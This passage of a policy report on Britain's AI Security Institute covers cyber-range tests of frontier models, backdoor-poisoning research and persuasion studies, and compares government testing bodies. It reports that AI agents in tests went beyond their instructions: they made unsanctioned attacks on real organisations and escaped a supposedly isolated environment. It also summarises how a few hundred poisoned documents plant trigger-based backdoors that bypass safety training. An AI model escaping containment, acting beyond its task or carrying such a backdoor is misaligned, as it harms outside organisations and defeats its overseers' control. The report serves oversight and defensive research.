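The institute measured this lag by finding, for each open-weight model, the earlier closed model that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks, which put it four months behind. On the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. The institute gives less weight to the ranges because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because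 it loses track of a long task.

At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse on "The Last Ones" than a closed model seven months older, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the range "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the range once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times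 for the best closed models.

The two bodies also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any task, whereas the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

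The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows the most the models can do, not what a customer could get from them. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also rests on ExploitBench alone because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Still, an open-weight model finished "The Last Ones" about three months after the first closed model did, although much less reliably. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence.

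The timing of this assessment was as valuable to Britain as its content, because defenders had a government measurement of the model before anyone could download it. The institute also did not need an agreement with an American company to test the Chinese model, and no developer can prevent a retest once the weights are public.

The institute measured the 4-to-7-month lag on models comparable to those that preceded the April 2026 jump. It warned that open-weight models might not reproduce that jump on the same schedule.

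### When the institute's own tests went wrong

In the summer of 2026 the institute found that AI agents, which are models that can act on a computer on their own, had gone beyond their instructions on the live internet during a routine cyber test. Its incident report described "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents took 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. One of the models, Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software or services that other organisations rely on.

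One run in twelve is a bad record for a test that should affect nobody outside the laboratory. The institute had also had some warning from an experiment it published in April, in which an open-source agent confined to one of its test environments identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. To its credit, the institute found the summer incident itself and disclosed it. On 1 October it described changes to its security and the work that remained, and three weeks later it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

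OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when its models broke out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that the models had "gone rogue", arguing that they followed their operators' instructions and that the operators failed to enforce any boundary. They conclude that containment is a separate discipline, which an organisation can practise on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model.

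That conclusion is encouraging for a country in Britain's position, but it means a testing body needs a wider range of skills. The institute hired people who could get models to carry out attacks, and it also needs people who can build a sealed environment, watch the agents while they work and stop a run at once. In August the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and said that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". Because the institute is part of the British government, a test that damaged a company abroad would be a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one.

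The institute has since begun measuring this kind of behaviour. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The other tests in this section measure what a model can do when told to attack, whereas this one measures what it does without being told. A company deciding whether to run an agent on its network also needs to know this.

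### Zero Energy

With "The Last Ones" nearly exhausted, the institute spent five months building a harder range with SpecterOps. "Zero Energy" simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security controls, and the designers did not deliberately include a route to the goal, administrative control of the research systems. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute expected no public model to solve the range in 2026.

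On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had succeeded on the cyber range. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it, and the model succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs, and an infrastructure fault ended the other. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

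The five hours in that headline were the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and $168, and for GPT-6 Astra as 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, but it is enough to put the true success rate on this network above about 75 per cent. The institute also noted that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on any earlier range.

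It is less clear how well the result applies to real networks. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was responding to alerts. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A configuration error that the institute's review had missed also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, though no passwords. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, quotes the institute's admission that the models in effect started inside a network that an attacker had already entered.

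Even so, the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported. That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the results. But the findings do not set a minimum for the danger to a real company, where watchful defenders and working safeguards would make the attack harder than in the test.

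Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, interpreted the results with about the right caution. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he said they did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, and he told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expected open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027.

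### What developers' own reports could not have told Britain

OpenAI reached a similar view of Astra first. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework, which includes models that can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. It later rated both Astra models Critical. The institute's results support that rating, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes, but they did not reveal anything OpenAI had concealed.

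Confirmation from the institute is still useful. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI companies need to attract enormous investment and have mixed their product announcements with alarming claims about what the products can do. A government that hears such a claim only from the seller cannot tell whether it is a real warning or advertising. The institute sells no models, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate, although it depends on the developers for access.

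The clearest benefit of the institute's tests is that they allow comparison across companies. Anthropic could report that Mythos Preview was a leap, but it could not show whether other companies' models had advanced as far. The institute put GPT-5.5 through the same tests within weeks and found it about equal. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the institute concluded hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. That changes what a government should do, because restricting one company's model would then gain very little time. The institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the same comparison can't yet be made there.

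The record on early warning is more mixed. On 15 April, Kendall wrote to business leaders that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She also said that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, a faster and broader claim than the institute's estimate of 4.7 months, which covered only the length of certain cyber tasks. The government's cyber coordination centre later tried frontier models in its own defences, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. In the spring, the tests gave ministers evidence they could act on within days, but the Zero Energy result for GPT-6 Astra reached the public about three months after OpenAI began releasing the model. The institute also kept revising its forecasts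 upwards throughout 2026 because they were too low, so its measurements are a more reliable guide to current frontier capabilities than to those six months ahead.

Nobody outside the British and American governments seems to have published a repeat of either "The Last Ones" or Zero Energy. CAISI took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, but that was joint work, not an independent check. For Astra, the closest to an independent check is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, from 17 to 39 per cent on hard challenges and from 27 to 59 per cent on complete attack scenarios, but neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. The change from no successes to all successes on Zero Energy therefore probably overstates the improvement, because a single network has only one threshold,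 and a model is either above or below it.

Publishing the ranges would let anyone repeat the tests, but developers could then train their models on the ranges, which would spoil the results. The institute could instead lend a range to a team at CAISI or a British university, on condition that the team keeps it private and publishes its findings. The institute already plans a corrected version of Zero Energy, in which models will start from both outside and inside the network. It also plans to test other companies' models.

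## Safety research in Britain and the access it needs

The institute cannot test closed models if developers withdraw access, but much other safety research can continue. A mathematician trying to prove that a program obeys a rule needs nothing from an AI company, and a psychologist measuring how well a chatbot changes people's minds needs only an ordinary paid account. The table shows the most that a foreign developer must supply for each kind of work. "Special access" means anything a paying customer cannot get, such as an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off.

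| Kind of research | What a foreign developer must supply | If the developer withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof that a system meets a safety rule | Nothing | No effect |
| Experiments that retrain a model or examine its internal workings | Open weights | Work continues on copies already downloaded |
| Experiments on how a model already on sale affects people | Paid use of a closed model | Researchers have to switch to another company's model |
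| Tests of safeguards before release | Special access | Work on that model stops |
| Studies of a company's own training methods | A joint project inside the company | Work stops, and outsiders cannot repeat it |

A single study can combine several of these, as a British experiment with Anthropic on training data did.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents there that teach a model a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests therefore tend to miss it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how many such documents an attacker needs. The team came mainly from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's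 national institute for data science and AI.

In this study, 250 documents were enough to poison the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. For the largest model here, 0.1 per cent would be about 155,000 documents of the length the team used.

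The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Of these, 36 received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that ratio. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

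The team detected this by measuring perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

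A developer therefore cannot rely on the volume of clean text to dilute an attack. But Souly and colleagues did not show a complete attack on a product or test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Gibberish is also simpler to teach than a behaviour such as stealing passwords, and their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.

Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute ran the early experiments that suggested the hypothesis. Britain then got the 72-model experiment from Anthropic, where Javier Rando designed and ran it with advice from two colleagues.

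Britain probably had enough compute to train all 72 models. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the models together needed roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If a modern AI processor manages 400 trillion operations a second in practice, the training would take about 175,000 processor-hours. The public supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,400 processors, according to *UK Sovereign AI* by Hazell (2026), who works for the Bristol centre that runs it. It could train the models in a day and a half if it did nothing else. Experienced staff were scarcer than compute, and Anthropic had people who had trained models from scratch before.

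### A hidden exception to safety training

The same team also studied safety training, the stage at which a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute ran most of this work, largely using open weights. She further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on ordinary questions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired harmful questions containing a trigger phrase with harmful answers.

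The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless it saw the trigger. When the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack worked about as well as before, because success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Without the trigger, the model also did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model, so it would have looked safe to an inspector who did not know the trigger phrase.

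Some of this work needed more than a model's finished weights. In a related experiment, the team taught Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, to switch from English to German at a trigger. EleutherAI, the open research group behind Pythia, had published its code and copies of the model from successive stages of training, so the team could restart training from the halfway point, add the poisoned text, and watch the backdoor weaken as the model trained on clean text. Some backdoors faded faster than others, and the team could not explain why. This kind of experiment is much harder when a company publishes only the finished weights.

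### Persuading the public

The institute's persuasion experiments depended more on closed models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

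The researchers found that simple instructions and training mattered more than model size or personal data, the factors many people had feared. When they told models to use facts and evidence, the average shift in opinion rose from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, presumably because OpenAI had trained the later one differently.

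The most persuasive models were often less accurate. Across all the conversations, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. The figure for the later version of GPT-4o fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to argue from facts.

The team also tried to make models more persuasive. They used conversations from the first experiment to train a scoring model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most, then sent the reply it ranked highest out of at least 12 candidates. This raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the earlier GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need a frontier model, and safeguards on closed products would not stop them.

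A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. Most of the conversations used closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models beat random members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses.

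Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. This did not reliably make them more persuasive. The AI still led them by about 4 points, but the lead disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's advantage seems to come from producing more information than a person can type in the same time.

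In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. Participants had also been paid to hold a political conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would do unprompted. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can shift opinions in a single sitting, but much weaker evidence that it could swing an election.

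Most of this research needed only commercially available models, and the institute paid for the follow-up itself. The team published its data and code, so outsiders can check the statistics, but the institute withholds most of the conversations because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

### Safeguards and shared software

Testing safeguards requires more from developers. In these tests, the institute has found serious gaps in every leading model it has attacked.

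In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, free open-source software for running tests on AI models. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them (including any tools the model may use) and a method of scoring the answers. Researchers can keep all three the same and change only the model, whether they run it on their own machines or reach it through a developer's service. The American testing group METR moved its tests to Inspect in January 2026.

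This gives Britain some influence over how others test models, and no developer can take it away. But two teams' results may not be comparable even if both use Inspect, because they can choose different tasks or token limits.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also pays outside researchers to work on alignment. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* names Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, along with charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

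More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 applications and helped the applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, an average of about £450,000 each if they share the whole sum. Successful teams can also get compute and advice from the institute's scientists. In Canada, CIFAR, a research organisation that is part of the coalition, announced four projects, each receiving $165,000 for one year.

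The fund's projects include work in mathematics, economics, cryptography, game theory and learning theory, which studies what a system can learn from a given amount of data. Much of this research needs little from AI companies, so it could continue through a dispute over access. The winners work in eight countries. This suits a field where useful results are usually published, but it means some of the new expertise will be outside Britain.

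The first grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the project by its results. Its future is also less certain than ministers suggested. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August the project's website said the AI Security Institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who hire staff with one grant need to know whether there will be another.

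### Does company money compromise the research?

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and the companies funding the project provided a larger share in total. The institute also tests these companies' models. Researchers who hope for a second grant might avoid questions that would embarrass a sponsor, and nobody would notice because they would never write those proposals.

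OpenAI replies, in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, that its money does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects. It adds that outside teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". This is a fair answer about individual grants, because the company gave cash to a fund with many backers and reviewers chose the projects. It is less reassuring about the size of any later round, which might depend on whether the companies liked the first. The institute could reduce the concern by publishing what each company gave and barring sponsors from any part in selection.

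Donated access makes the recipient more dependent on the donor than donated cash does. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* sets out £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contribution consists of compute, credits for using their models, technical support and trusted access to some of their most capable systems.

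The lab can spend OpenAI's model credits only on OpenAI's models, at prices OpenAI sets, whereas it could spend a cash grant with any supplier. The credits also lose their value if access ends. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, but that status will not protect its scientists if they build their methods around a model that a company later withdraws. They would be wise to keep an open-weight alternative working from the start.

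People also move between government and AI companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI action plan, formerly advised the prime minister and now leads international affairs at Anthropic. One of the companies supplying the lab therefore employs someone who knows the government's AI policy from the inside, though this is not evidence of improper influence.

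More public money would help the institute buy access instead of accepting it for free. The October package included an extra £120 million for the institute, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is nearly two years of its existing funding. However, the models the institute most wants to test early are those that companies have not put on sale, so it cannot buy access to them.

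### ARIA and the search for proof

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to fund high-risk research, supports work that depends much less on AI companies. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some teams in its Safeguarded AI programme work on formal verification, mathematically proving that a system meets a written specification. Others work on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together, or on how society could adopt such systems.

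Testing can show that a controller for a power grid behaved safely in a million simulations, but a proof could cover every situation that the specification describes. A simple program can also check the proof, so engineers don't have to trust whoever produced it. British engineers could in principle ask a closed American model to design the controller and prove it safe, and then check the proof themselves.

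The difficulty is specifying what counts as safe. Engineers can state the exact voltage a grid must not exceed, but nobody has written a complete mathematical definition of a harmless conversation. A proof also doesn't cover events missing from its description of the world. The approach looks more promising for machinery and software with clear limits than for a general-purpose chatbot, so it complements the institute's tests but cannot replace them.

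### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute shows that a national institute can disappoint even with public money and strong universities behind it. The government founded it in 2015 and gave it £42 million for its first five years. It grew into a joint venture of 13 universities and a research council, and by 2024 it had 440 staff. Its 2023 strategy covered health, the environment and national security.

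In October 2024 the Turing began a redundancy consultation that affected about 140 people. Two months later, 93 employees wrote to the board to say they had no confidence in the executive leadership. Their complaints included a lack of direction and accountability. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, demanded new leadership and a focus on defence and national security, and in August he warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding. Staff took their concerns to the Charity Commission, and the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave.

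The commission closed the case in March 2026 with formal advice to the trustees but no statutory inquiry. In April a review by UK Research and Innovation, the Turing's main public funder, found the institute underperforming on strategy and value for money. George Williamson became chief executive in May, with a brief to concentrate on national resilience. He had previously run the government centre that develops communications technology for national security.

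The Turing's broad remit and many owners probably made it hard to choose priorities. The AI Security Institute has a narrower task, and ministers have given it more freedom to hire. Yet both bodies depend on ministers who can change their direction within months, and the Turing's new focus will make it harder to publish some of its work. The Turing still did good research during the worst of its troubles, when Chapman and his colleagues there helped to produce the poisoning study.

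The government has also funded universities directly. In June 2026, it awarded labs at Oxford and UCL £60m for AI, more than twice the value of the whole Alignment Project (Saran, 2026).

### How far sovereignty helps

Hazell calls Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". That case is only partly convincing for safety research. Researchers could not have kept those models running on Isambard-AI, because Anthropic held the weights. But a withdrawal of that kind would not have interrupted the Llama and Pythia experiments, because the researchers already had copies of the weights and British machines to run them on. Those weights were foreign, so this independence did not require a British model.

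Open weights also make research easier to repeat. The two versions of GPT-4o in the persuasion experiments had the same name but behaved quite differently, and OpenAI can retire either at any time. A researcher who downloads Llama 3.1 can run exactly the same model in ten years.

The weakness of this approach is that the models people use most may behave differently from the ones researchers can download. The poisoning and persuasion studies give some direct evidence on this.

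| Finding | Open-weight or older models | Closed or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning depends on the number of bad examples, not their share | Held for Llama 3.1 8B | Held for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Choosing replies with a scoring model increases persuasion | Added 2.3 points | Added 0.6 points |
| Tenfold more training compute increases persuasion | Added 1.8 points | Added 0.3 points, not distinguishable from zero |
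| More factual claims go with more persuasion | Held in the 2025 experiments | Held in the 2026 experiments |

Results from open-weight models can be misleading about the companies' own models. Testing the scoring model only on Llama would have overestimated its effect on the companies' models almost fourfold. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' training makes a model's replies more alike, so picking the best one helps less. Similarly, the effect of model size was clear among open-weight models that the team had trained in the same way, but disappeared among models that companies had trained by different, secret methods.

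The explanations held up better than the measurements. In 2025 the team argued that AI might outperform even elite human persuaders because it could produce so much information so quickly, and the 2026 experiments with newer models supported this. The poisoning result also carried over from an open-weight model to a closed one, GPT-3.5, although that model was already old when the team tested it and is a poor guide to frontier models. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only two research programmes.

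British researchers can therefore use open weights to work out why something happens, and then pay to check the result on the newest closed models. The persuasion team did this with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, then among the most advanced models. Researchers can afford such checks while a model is on sale, but they need the developer's permission to test a model that is unreleased or withdrawn.

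## Government testing bodies in the United States, the European Union and smaller states

Britain has a well-funded testing institute but no frontier developer of its own, and the institute has no legal power over developers. The United States has frontier developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models. The European Union has strong legal powers but is still building the capacity to use them. Singapore, South Korea and Japan run small institutes with none of these advantages. These governments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but their records give some idea of what funding, legal powers and domestic developers each contribute.

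### The United States

Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the British one, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Donald Trump's administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Since October 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it did almost all of its public work under the older names.

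CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* confirms the amount and reports the same figure for the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it also counts half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. Both ratios are about right, since the British institute's £66 million is nearly nine times CAISI's regular funding and nearly six times the total with the loan.

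The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. CAISI lacks staff more than expertise, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI and examines some of their models before release. Developers grant this access voluntarily, as they do in Britain, and have no legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

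The available evidence suggests that the British institute finds more vulnerabilities than CAISI, even though the developers are based in the United States. Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This is not a full count, because companies choose what to put in these documents and CAISI may have reported some flaws privately. Still, it suggests that extra staff and money help a testing body more than being in the same country as the companies.

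Jurisdiction gives power to the American government as a whole, and CAISI has little say in how the government uses it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export order of June 2026, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the order, which resulted from a contest among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. The autumn request that developers withhold new models from British testers also came from the White House.

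In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Fall replaced him and resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, who heads the parent institute, has been acting director since. In May the Commerce Department took details of the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still came out in July.

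By November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The British institute has continued to publish despite being close to the head of government, but no statute would protect either body if a leader wanted to suppress its findings.

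In June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that it needed more, because the experts it wants can easily earn more at companies. A larger budget would let CAISI do more testing, but the White House could still ignore the results.

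### The European Union

The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission and dates from May 2024. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The law gives it a series of increasingly forceful steps:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, for example when the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying.
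- Under Article 93 it can request corrective measures, and in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the power to evaluate includes models not yet on sale. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

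These powers apply wherever the developer is based. American companies want to sell to several hundred million Europeans, which gives the EU leverage over them that its own AI industry could not provide. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model's weights under an open licence does not exempt a developer from the rules on the most dangerous models. Britain has a smaller market, but it could use the same kind of leverage if Parliament passed a law.

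So far the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. But Arab48 says the 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had to describe their safety measures. It may have confused the two sets of requests.

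In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had questioned developers about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The first set of August requests covered the same topics, so she was probably describing those. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office wanted to know about the summer incidents in which the companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems, and had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

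A British tester in that position can only ask again, whereas the AI Office can move on to an evaluation or a fine. However, legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents escaped during the companies' own tests rather than while serving customers. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life.

The office's technical ability lags behind its legal power. In September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). However, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 outside experts. It was also one of three bodies that ran the cyber tests in an international exercise in 2025, according to the European Commission's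 *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But those tests used published models and published tasks, which are much easier to work with than an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off.

Even with legal access, the EU AI Office must still work out what to look for. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office is enforcing rules whose key terms developers still partly define, including what counts as safe and when a company has tested enough. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so that developers would have to disclose them but could still make them as they wish. Hungary wants to go further and place EU safety teams inside the companies. Both ideas would help, but officials would still need enough experience to recognise when a developer's reasons for ending a test are bad.

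Britain has roughly the opposite problem, and could probably pass a law faster than the EU could hire and train a hundred specialists.

### Singapore, South Korea and Japan

The smaller institutes have budgets closer to CAISI's than to Britain's. Singapore's institute, at Nanyang Technological University, receives S$10 million a year. South Korea planned between 10 and 20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff when it set up its institute in 2024. Japan's institute had about 23 people at an early count. Canada is spending C$50 million over five years, and Australia A$29.9 million over four. At recent exchange rates, the four known budgets each come to roughly £3 million to £11 million a year.

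Institutes of this size cannot test every new frontier model in depth, and they have mostly not tried to. Singapore has specialised in testing how models behave in different languages and has led two international tests using its own open-source software, Moonshot. South Korea used one of those tests to study how model size affects the safety of agents. Larger models generally did better, but one large model did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family, and the Korean team could not explain why. Japan independently repeated part of a multilingual test to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

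These contributions are useful for the money. They required people who know a language well or have time to study a method, and did not require early access to anyone's model.

### What the joint tests found

In November 2024 ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, formed an international network of safety institutes. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American institute had also dropped from its name.

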